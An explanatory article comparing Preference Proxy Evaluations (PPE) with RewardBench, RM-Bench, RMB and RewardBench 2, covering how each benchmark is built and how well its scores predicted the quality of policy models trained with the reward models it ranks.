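# Evan Frick's Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) compared with RewardBench and other reward model benchmarks

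## What reward model benchmarks test, and how PPE differs from the others

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses in place of human judges while developers train it. Frick, Li and colleagues introduced PPE at UC Berkeley in October 2024, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had released RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark, seven months earlier. Both are meant to help developers pick the reward model that will train the best language model.

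Evan Frick, PPE's first author, was a Berkeley student who also trained models professionally. Frick was second author of Starling-7B (2023), a chat model trained on AI feedback, and first author of Athene-70B (2024), a chat model from the company Nexusflow. PPE's rankings include Athene-70B's companion reward models. Frick also worked on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. PPE's human votes come from this site.

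### Reward models and the cost of testing them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for a likeable response, so developers learn one from examples. People see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one, which gives a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, the training assumes that the chance of a person choosing one response over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

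$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

The reward model then guides the training of the policy model, the language model that users will talk to. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy model keeps generating new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy model on a fixed set of preference pairs, without generating new responses. A reward model can be used only before this training, to pick the preferred response in each pair. Frick and colleagues count DPO as RLHF. Best-of-N sampling needs no training. A language model generates N responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward score.

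Developers care about downstream performance, meaning the quality of the policy model after training or of the selected responses. The direct way to measure it is to train a policy model with each candidate reward model and have people judge the results. Frick and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a plain-language summary of PPE, puts the cost of such training at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, which developers would have to pay again for every new reward model.

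A benchmark replaces the training run by having the reward model score a fixed set of responses whose quality is already established. This makes the benchmark a proxy for a proxy, since the reward model is itself a substitute for people. Its value depends on whether its scores rise and fall with downstream performance, which correlation measures on a scale from -1 to 1. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation compares only the rank orders. If a benchmark ranks nine reward models in the same order as the nine policy models trained with them, the Spearman correlation is 1. If the order is reversed, it is -1, and a value near 0 means the benchmark is no guide to how the policy models will rank. PPE ran this check against human votes on trained models, while RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2 relied on automatic scoring.

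### Accuracy

The measure common to all of these benchmarks is accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the better response higher. For a set D of preference pairs, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\,\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses in four pairs these scores: 3.1 and 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, 2.2 and 2.9, 5.0 and -1.0. It has three pairs right, so its accuracy is 75%, against 50% for guessing. The lead of 0.1 in the second pair counts for as much as the lead of 6 in the fourth.

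Some benchmarks compare one right response with several wrong ones and require the reward model to score the right one highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes the popularity of accuracy largely to convenience, because measuring it requires only labels for which response is better, not a true measure of quality. The paper also objects that accuracy treats every disagreement with the truth as harmful, although different errors affect training differently.

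### Curated pairs, and PPE's objection to them

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench from 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. They wanted every label to have a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so that a good reward model could in principle get every pair right. Most of the 358 chat pairs compare a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the small Alpaca model. Most of the 456 hard chat pairs come from LLMBar, a dataset built to fool AI judges, in which the rejected response can look polished while answering a slightly different prompt. Another 740 pairs test safety, and the remaining 1,431 test reasoning. Of the reasoning pairs, 984 compare working code with buggy code, and 447 compare a reference solution to a math problem with a model's wrong solution.

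When Lambert announced RewardBench in Interconnects' *Evaluations*, he called it "mostly infrastructure and a starting point for more to come". Parts of it were easy for reward models from early on. One model in the paper's table of leading models scored 99.4% on the chat section.

Frick and colleagues doubt that pairs like these resemble the responses a reward model scores during training. If somebody makes a rejected response by damaging a good one, or by altering the prompt, the error reflects that person's idea of what errors look like. A reward model might score well just by detecting signs of tampering. In a PPO run, it has to distinguish between many responses from a single policy model, with whatever mistakes that model makes. Frick and colleagues also object that benchmark builders often have an AI judge pick the better response and a person verify the choice, which lets the judge's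 biases into the labels.

These complaints apply only partly to RewardBench. The first fits the buggy code and most of the hard chat pairs well. It fits the wrong mathematics solutions less well, since real models produced them. But humans wrote the chosen solutions they are paired with, so a reward model could use authorship as well as correctness to tell the two apart. The complaint about AI judges applies less, because RewardBench takes ratings from MT-Bench, a test with AI judges, for only 105 pairs, and people checked the labels.

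### What PPE uses instead

PPE's first dataset consists of human votes. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 Chatbot Arena battles between 20 strong models, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept a sample of 16,038. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts were in over 121 languages, with a little more than half in English. Most of the 20 models had already been trained with RLHF, which Frick and colleagues expected to make the models' responses harder to tell apart. Because people keep voting on the website, they can collect a new set whenever the old one leaks into training data.

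Real votes are noisy. Lambert and colleagues had pointed out that accuracy on older human preference test sets peaks at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree with one another, and PPE's votes look similar. The best reward model on them, Athene-RM-70B, reaches 66.6%, and the best AI judge, an ensemble, reaches 68.6%. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that preference labels are subjective and therefore a questionable target for training, and they prefer questions with a right answer.

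The prompts in PPE's second dataset come from five existing tests whose answers a program can mark right or wrong: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (coding) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, each answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt. PPE excluded prompts that a model always got right or always got wrong, and in most cases also those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, where a lucky guess could be mistaken for knowledge. That left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

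All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising which response came from a stronger model. This part of PPE most directly answers the objection to staged errors, because nobody planted the errors in these responses. But it assumes that an expert would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one, however badly the correct one reads.

### PPE's metrics

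Frick and colleagues compute 12 metrics, of which a few matter most. One is each reward model's accuracy on the human votes, excluding ties. Another is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the 20 chatbots, one based on the reward model's scores and the other on the human votes.

Accuracy and rank correlation can disagree. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of any reward model on PPE's votes, 56.6%, yet its ranking of the 20 chatbots correlates with the human ranking at 0.95. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours the longer response, has a higher accuracy, 59.8%, but a rank correlation of only 0.34. This is probably because errors on single battles cancel out over the roughly 1,600 battles per chatbot, unless they lean the same way, as they do when a model favours longer responses. LMArena therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model to train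 with, and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking models.

On the correctness data the main tool is the best-of-N curve, which PPE's paper calls best of K. For each N from 1 to 32, take N responses to a prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and record whether it is correct. Averaged over many draws, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_N}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s\in S_N} r(s)\right)\right]$$

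where S_N is a random set of N responses and g is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. If a language model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a perfect reward model would find a correct response among four in about 76% of draws, while random picking would stay at 30%. Real reward models fall somewhere between, and their curves do not always keep rising. More responses mean more chances of a correct one, but also more chances of a wrong one that happens to earn a very high score. The point at which pushing the reward score higher makes responses worse is called over-optimization, and many reward models show it on PPE's coding prompts. PPE records the highest point of each curve, its end point at N = 32, and its average squared distance from a perfect selector.

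The last of the main metrics is the area under the ROC curve. PPE rescales the 32 scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, then measures how well the rescaled scores separate correct from incorrect responses at every possible cut-off. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The area can be read as the probability that a randomly drawn correct response scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. Athene-RM-70B averages 0.68 across the five tests. NaiveVerbosityModel averages 0.47 and drops to 0.33 on coding, where longer programs are evidently wrong more often.

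### RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2

Frick and colleagues call RewardBench "the first and only previous" benchmark for RLHF reward models, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, likewise describe it as the only existing one. This was reasonable at the time of writing but soon went out of date, because RMB, PPE and RM-Bench all appeared within about ten days of each other in October 2024. PPE's narrower claim, to be the first benchmark tied to human votes on trained models, still holds.

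In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) share Frick and colleagues' doubts about pairs that match a strong model against a weak one, and they illustrate the problem with a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second response wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" but is otherwise identical. A third repeats the mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored the three responses 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. Under the accuracy formula, the model gets the first comparison right by only 0.01, but it gets the second wrong because it scores the longer incorrect response above the correct one.

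To test for this systematically, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, right and wrong, in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. They compared the right response in each style with the wrong response in each style, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The hard comparisons are those in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. On the chat prompts, one reward model's accuracy was 84% when both responses were concise and 2% when the right response was concise and the wrong one had Markdown formatting. PPE's objection to staged errors applies to the chat responses, because Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert the errors, but not to the mathematics and coding responses, whose errors turned up through repeated sampling, much as in PPE.

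RMB aims for breadth. Zhou and colleagues sorted real user prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, because people want different things in different situations (a short answer may suit a summary but not a story). Fourteen language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 graded them on a five-point scale, which yielded over 18,000 pairs. Frick and colleagues distrust this labelling method. In a sample checked against human judgements, RMB's labels agreed 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, compared with 75% and 89% for RewardBench's labels. So GPT-4 did no worse than RewardBench's curation on helpfulness, though people would dispute about a quarter of its labels there. RMB also includes best-of-N lists, on which a reward model gets credit only if it scores the winning response above every losing one.

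RewardBench 2 came from largely the same group as the original and appeared at ICLR 2026 as *RewardEval*. Malik and colleagues wanted to address a different weakness, prompt reuse. If a reward model benchmark takes its prompts from the tests later used to measure the policy model, the two sets of scores may agree partly because of the overlap. This criticism applies to PPE's correctness data but not to its human votes. About 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The exception is the Ties section, which has questions with several valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should score every valid answer above every invalid one without strongly favouring one valid answer over another.

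| Benchmark | Source of labels | Source of prompts | Size | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Curated pairs, checked by people | Mostly existing test sets | 2,985 prompts | Chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning |
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena votes | Chatbot Arena users | 16,038 votes | General use, with subsets such as mathematics and coding |
| PPE, correctness | Programs | Five existing tests | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Knowledge, mathematics, science, coding, instructions |
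| RM-Bench | Human checks, unit tests, answer keys | Existing test sets | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Chat, mathematics, code, safety |
| RMB | GPT-4 grades | Mostly real users | Over 18,000 pairs | 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios |
| RewardBench 2 | Mixed, by domain | Mostly unseen user prompts | 1,865 prompts | Factuality, instructions, mathematics, safety, focus, ties |

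### The missing safety section

PPE is the only one of the five benchmarks without a safety section. In each of the other four, between a quarter and a third of the prompts are about safety. PPE excludes Chatbot Arena conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful, and none of the five tests behind its correctness data covers refusing dangerous requests.

The safety sections test whether a reward model favors complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. RM-Bench, for example, has 284 harmful prompts, such as how to make a bomb, where the reward model should score a refusal higher, and 157 that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where it should score the helpful response higher. RMB also includes cases where both responses are harmless but one is better, such as when a person mentions self-harm and needs more than a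 flat refusal. A reward model that scored compliance above refusal on every dangerous request could score much lower on any of these benchmarks, but its PPE score would hardly change.

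## Evidence from human votes: PPE's experiment and its finding against RewardBench

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of the same language model, each with a different reward model, and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the resulting models. They then checked how well PPE's and RewardBench's scores had predicted the votes.

### Training and voting

The nine reward models were popular and fairly new, and most did well on RewardBench. Frick and colleagues expected such models to be the hardest to tell apart, and they tested only nine because of the cost. The policy model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta.

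Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the pool of Chatbot Arena conversations that also supplied PPE's preference test, and MMLU-Pro and MATH supplied 500 each. Llama generated 16 responses to each prompt at varying levels of randomness, for a total of 128,000. Each reward model scored all of them, and its top-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen response in a preference pair. For the rejected response, Frick and colleagues drew a rank at random for each prompt and used the same rank for every reward model. If they drew rank 9, each reward model's ninth-best response became the rejected one. The nine training sets therefore differed only in how the reward models had ranked the same responses to the same prompts.

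DPO then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original Llama gives to it, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is a constant, here 0.1, that governs how far the model may drift from the original. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward scores do not appear in the formula, so the size of the chosen response's lead matters as little here as it does for accuracy.

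From 10 to 16 September 2024, the nine trained models competed on Chatbot Arena against each other and against three unmodified Llama models. Users saw the models' names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,030 per model. Frick and colleagues estimate that 6,120 people took part, at least half of whom voted only once. (They give the same figure of 6,120 for the separate 16,038-vote preference test, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The figure fits the experiment, where they report an average of 1.99 votes per person.)

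### The results

The table gives each reward model's PPE accuracies and the Arena score of the policy model trained with it. RewardBench scores for OffsetBias, ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and those for four others come from *ReasonGRM* (2025).

| Reward model used | PPE human preference accuracy | PPE correctness accuracy | RewardBench | Arena score (95% interval) |
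|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | – | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | – | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 86.6 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 89.0 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 90.4 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 92.5 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
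| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 93.8 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 90.2 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 92.2 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point gap between the best and worst trained models means that users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of decisive votes. The choice of reward model therefore made a moderate difference. Four of the nine trained models scored below the original Llama, though within its margin of error, so the votes showed no detectable improvement from training with those reward models. Four others clearly beat it. The model trained with Athene-RM-70B came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228 and is almost nine times as large.

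Size did not help the reward models much either. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine, came last, although according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) it had the highest RewardBench accuracy of any model when Nvidia released it. InternLM2-7B-Reward beat the larger InternLM2 model by 31 points, although the larger one did better on both RewardBench and PPE's correctness data. Only the human preference test correctly ranked the smaller model higher, by one percentage point.

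### Which scores predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues correlated the Arena scores with PPE results on five metrics for each of the five correctness tests and seven metrics for each of seven categories of human preference prompts. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, with a headline correlation of 0.77 (given in the paper as 77%). The correlation is 0.71 using the accuracies in the table, which cover all of PPE's human votes, and 0.79 using accuracy on coding prompts alone.

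Predictions improved further when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories. They put the categories on a common scale and took a value near the bottom of each model's results instead of the average. The correlation for accuracy then peaked at 0.80. They suggest this is because the language model can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. With nine models, however, the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is far too small to support that explanation.

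The Spearman correlation between a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the human ranking barely predicted how well the model trained with that reward model did in the human vote. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human ranking most closely, but the model trained with it tied for seventh place, while the one trained with OffsetBias, which matched least closely, finished fourth. Frick and colleagues suggest that such rankings are too coarse a measure. This fits their training method, DPO, which learns from one choice per prompt.

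The correctness data predicted the votes less well than the human preference data did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to people not always preferring the correct response. Of the five correctness tests, mathematics predicted the votes best. The measures of over-optimization added little, perhaps because DPO gives the policy model fewer chances than PPO to find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

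Among the seven reward models in the table with a RewardBench score, the correlation between that score and the votes was -0.86. The lowest scorer produced the best policy model and the second-lowest produced the second best, while the three highest scorers all produced models that ranked below the original Llama.

Frick and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores with style control to test whether the top models had won only by producing the long, heavily formatted responses that voters may prefer. Style control adds differences in length and Markdown formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula so that a model gets no credit for votes won by its style. The top five models kept their order, though the lead of the Athene-RM-70B model over the original Llama shrank from 38 points to 32. The scores' correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly (from 0.71 to 0.66 for accuracy over all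 the votes), and those with the correctness data hardly changed. Style therefore accounts for a small part of PPE's success.

### How far nine models can be trusted

Frick and colleagues report no margin of error for the correlation of 0.77. With nine models, the standard Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. PPE could therefore be anywhere from nearly useless for choosing a reward model to almost as good as running the training.

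Even this interval is too optimistic, because it is valid only if Frick and colleagues chose the metric in advance. They calculated 74 correlations and reported the best. If none of the 74 metrics had any predictive value and all were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 by luck would be about 43%. The real chance is lower because the metrics overlap heavily and accuracy did well in several categories, but it is not negligible.

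The intervals around the Arena scores cover randomness in the voting but not in the training, because Frick and colleagues trained only one policy model per reward model. A second run with the same reward model might have scored several points higher or lower.

A few reward models also carry most of the correlation. Take PPE's correctness accuracy as x and the Arena score as y, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation over the nine trained models is

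$$\frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} \approx \frac{2.92}{\sqrt{0.00969 \times 2432}} \approx 0.60$$

Athene-RM-70B, which is highest on both measures, contributes 1.83 of the 2.92 in the numerator. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has the lowest accuracy and one of the lowest Arena scores, contributes another 1.01. The remaining seven reward models together add almost nothing. Without Athene-RM-70B the correlation drops to 0.33, and without both extremes it is about 0.05. (The accuracies are rounded to two decimals, so the second digit of each result is uncertain.)

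The next table repeats the calculation for other measures. Its figures are recalculations from the published scores, not results that Frick and colleagues report.

| Correlation with Arena score | All nine | Without Athene-RM-70B | Without either Athene model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference accuracy | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| PPE correctness accuracy, mean of five tests | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
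| PPE correctness accuracy, MATH only | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| RewardBench | – | – | -0.86 |

Removing the best models narrows the range of scores, which alone tends to weaken a correlation. The mathematics result still holds up fairly well, although it is the best of five. On the same seven reward models, PPE's correlations are weakly positive, while RewardBench's is strongly negative. The experiment therefore supports the claim that PPE predicted these votes better than RewardBench more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of PPE's accuracy.

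### Why RewardBench's correlation could turn negative

RewardBench could still be a good guide to reward models in general. Frick and colleagues' claim is limited to top models, and they had picked reward models that mostly scored high on it. If a benchmark has a correlation r with downstream performance over the full range of reward models, and the selected models' scores are only u times as spread out as the full range, the correlation among the selected models is roughly

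$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.7 and the selected models cover a quarter of the usual spread. The correlation among the selected models would be only about 0.24, and a sample of nine would show a negative correlation more than a quarter of the time. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

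Liu, Zeng and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the RewardBench scores of 31 open reward models with their average scores on newer benchmarks. The two generally rose together, but between about 80 and the low 90s on RewardBench, a higher score did not reliably mean a higher average on the newer benchmarks. This evidence is indirect because they compared benchmarks with each other, not with trained models. But the finding is unexpected from Liu and Zeng, who also built the two Skywork reward models, the highest RewardBench scorers of the seven.

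A narrow range and bad luck do not fully explain the correlation of -0.86, though. If the true correlation among top models were 0.24, a sample of seven would produce a figure that low only about once in a thousand tries. The way Frick and colleagues selected the models may also have contributed. They looked for popularity and novelty as well as high scores, so a reward model with a modest RewardBench score may have needed some other merit to be included. That can produce a negative correlation among the selected models even if none exists among reward models in general.

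Alternatively, RewardBench may have been measuring the wrong things by then. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Wang (2025) points out that the right and wrong solutions in its mathematics pairs are formatted differently, so a reward model can guess which is right without checking the mathematics. Wang also notes that the best score rose from 86% at launch in March 2024 to over 95% by December, which is probably about as high as the accuracy of the labels allows. A reward model that gains its last few points from such quirks would be no more useful for training, and might be less so.

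The scores by section in *ReasonGRM* suggest another explanation. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 98.6 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, higher than either Skywork model or Nemotron, but only 66.7 on the hard chat pairs, where Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4. That section accounts for 6.2 of the 7.2 points between the two models' overall scores. Chatbot Arena's voters may also often be fooled by the kind of polished but off-target response that the hard chat pairs contain. If so, RewardBench was measuring a real skill that the voters did not reward, and the negative correlation reflects the voters' weaknesses as much as the benchmark's. This is only a guess, because section scores are available for so few reward models, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

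### Chatbot Arena as both test and judge

PPE's human preference data had an advantage over RewardBench because its votes came from Chatbot Arena, which also supplied seven-eighths of the training prompts and the votes that decided the final result. Frick and colleagues state that the MMLU-Pro and MATH training prompts do not appear in PPE, but they do not say this about the 7,000 Arena prompts. Even without any overlap, much of the experiment measured how well one set of Arena votes predicts another. That is the right test for a developer who wants to please Arena's users, but a company building a tutor or a legal assistant has less reason to rely on it, because its users may want different things.

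The two winning reward models also have ties to PPE. Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu worked on both PPE and Athene. Wang, who has a different kind of stake after leading the work on the dataset behind Nemotron's reward model, notes that it is unclear whether Athene-RM-70B was trained on the same kind of data that PPE tests. If it was, the votes for its policy model would still be genuine, since the voters did not know which model was which. But Athene's high PPE score and its win on Chatbot Arena would then have a common cause, training on data that reflects Arena users' tastes, and the correlation would overstate how well PPE predicts the results of reward models trained on other data.

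Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for one base model and one training method, and that PPO may place different demands on a reward model. Alibaba's Qwen team tested its own reward model on RewardBench, RMB and PPE, and concluded in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that current benchmarks do not accurately predict how well a policy model will perform after reinforcement learning.

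Lambert and colleagues had never claimed that RewardBench predicted votes on trained models. When they launched it, they said that more work was needed to connect reward models' scores with the performance of the language models trained on them. Frick and colleagues did some of that work, but only for the qualities that Arena users vote on. Frick's team removed unsafe prompts before training, so a reward model that was unusually good at teaching a policy model to refuse dangerous requests would have scored higher on RewardBench's safety section but had almost no chance to do better in the votes.

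## Evidence from automatically scored experiments: best-of-N sampling, PPO and simulated preferences

RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2 also checked their benchmarks against downstream performance, but used programs and AI models to score the results. Automatic scoring costs far less than collecting votes, so they could test PPO, which PPE's experiment had left out, and many more reward models than PPE's nine. The definition of success also changes, because most of these tests check for correct answers, whereas Chatbot Arena's users vote for the response they prefer.

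### Two small checks: RM-Bench and RMB

For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used four reward models from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series and the policy model trained with each one using PPO. Each reward model had been trained on a different preference dataset of 60,000 examples, and the PPO settings were the same throughout. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench and the policy models' results in mathematics, coding and safety was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

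Those p-values fit a sample of 12, from four models times three domains. The same four reward models supply all 12 points, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, and chance could easily produce the gap between 0.55 and 0.21. Liu and colleagues also chose different accuracy measures for different domains. For mathematics and safety they used the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response. For coding they used comparisons with matching styles, because code tends to come in one style. The reasoning is sensible, but being free to choose the measure makes a good correlation easier to find. Some prompts also overlap, since RM-Bench draws its coding prompts from a version of HumanEval and some safety prompts from XSTest, and the policy models' tests include HumanEval+ and XSTest.

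Zhou and colleagues tested RMB with best-of-N sampling from five responses per prompt, written either all by one language model or by five different models. They used MixEval (a mixture of tests with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (harmful requests) to score the responses each reward model picked. RMB's ranking of the reward models correlated positively with their ranking on these tests, and its best-of-N lists generally correlated better than its pairs. RewardBench's ranking correlated poorly.

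GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels, though, and Arena-Hard normally uses GPT-4 as its judge, so part of the agreement may come from using the same model for both. Zhou and colleagues skipped PPO because it is slow and unstable. They found that, among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at -0.57. How well a benchmark predicts downstream performance can therefore depend heavily on whether the outcome test measures helpfulness or harmlessness.

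### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N sampling

In a much larger check, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model that had not yet undergone preference training, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected.

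The factuality section was the best single predictor. The mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well, so a developer focused on a narrow set of tasks could look at one section's score instead of the average score.

Two choices made a high correlation more likely. The 113 reward models covered a wide range of quality, which makes any correlation easier to see. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the responses with stronger language models, but dropped those models because so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice between them hardly mattered. Dropping them was a fair way to get a clear signal, but the benchmark will probably predict results with a strong language model less well than 0.87 suggests.

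### Seventeen PPO runs

The result for PPO was quite different. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged each policy model's results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1. Ai2's DPO version, trained on the preference data used to train most of the 17 reward models, averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models were decent and well matched to the policy model: they started from the same Tulu line and had learned from prompts like those used in the PPO runs. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policy models all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The best came from a reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Three deliberately bad reward models, trained on data with flipped labels, produced policy models at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark could therefore identify a bad reward model, but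 it could not tell a decent one from a very good one. (Malik and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint over several settings, which may hide differences in how reliably the reward models work.)

The remaining five reward models were good but mismatched. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They had the three highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17, but their policy models scored only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. The highest-scoring reward model improved the policy model by less than half a point. The other two started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on a different set of prompts, the Skywork preference data, and their policy models reached 57.0 and 58.5. Loosening the penalty that keeps the policy model near its starting point did not eliminate the gap.

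Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy model. The lineages they compared, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. They did not use reward models from unrelated families, such as Qwen, in the PPO runs because those models split text into tokens differently, which complicates training. In a separate test with 977 prompts, they found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model or its relatives. This preference may contribute to the lineage effect, but five runs are too few to establish a cause.

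For PPO training, RewardBench 2 recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model rather than downloading the top scorer. For best-of-N sampling, where the mismatched reward models did very well, it considers its scores a reasonable guide to choosing an off-the-shelf reward model.

### How PPE did on the same reward models

Malik and colleagues also scored these 17 reward models on PPE, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so this is the best available comparison of the benchmarks outside PPE's own paper. The correlations below were recalculated from their published scores. "Competent" excludes the three deliberately bad reward models, and "matched" also excludes the five mismatched ones.

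| Benchmark | Best-of-N, 14 competent | PPO, all 17 | PPO, 14 competent | PPO, 9 matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE human preference | 0.88 | 0.89 | -0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE correctness | 0.85 | 0.78 | -0.72 | -0.44 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 0.85 | -0.72 | -0.32 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | -0.72 | -0.26 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.81 | -0.81 | -0.10 |

In the first column, which uses data from RewardBench's own makers, both parts of PPE predicted best-of-N results among competent reward models better than RewardBench or RewardBench 2 did. PPE's correctness data has an unfair advantage because two of its five tests, MATH and IFEval, are also among the seven best-of-N tests. PPE's human votes have no such overlap and did slightly better than the correctness data. The exact order is uncertain because there are 14 reward models and several are near copies of each other.

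Every benchmark appears to predict PPO results well across all 17 reward models, but not once the three bad ones are excluded. The negative figures for the remaining 14 come mostly from the mismatched reward models, which score high on the benchmarks but produce poor policy models. The figures for the nine matched reward models are weak evidence because the scores of their policy models differ by barely a point.

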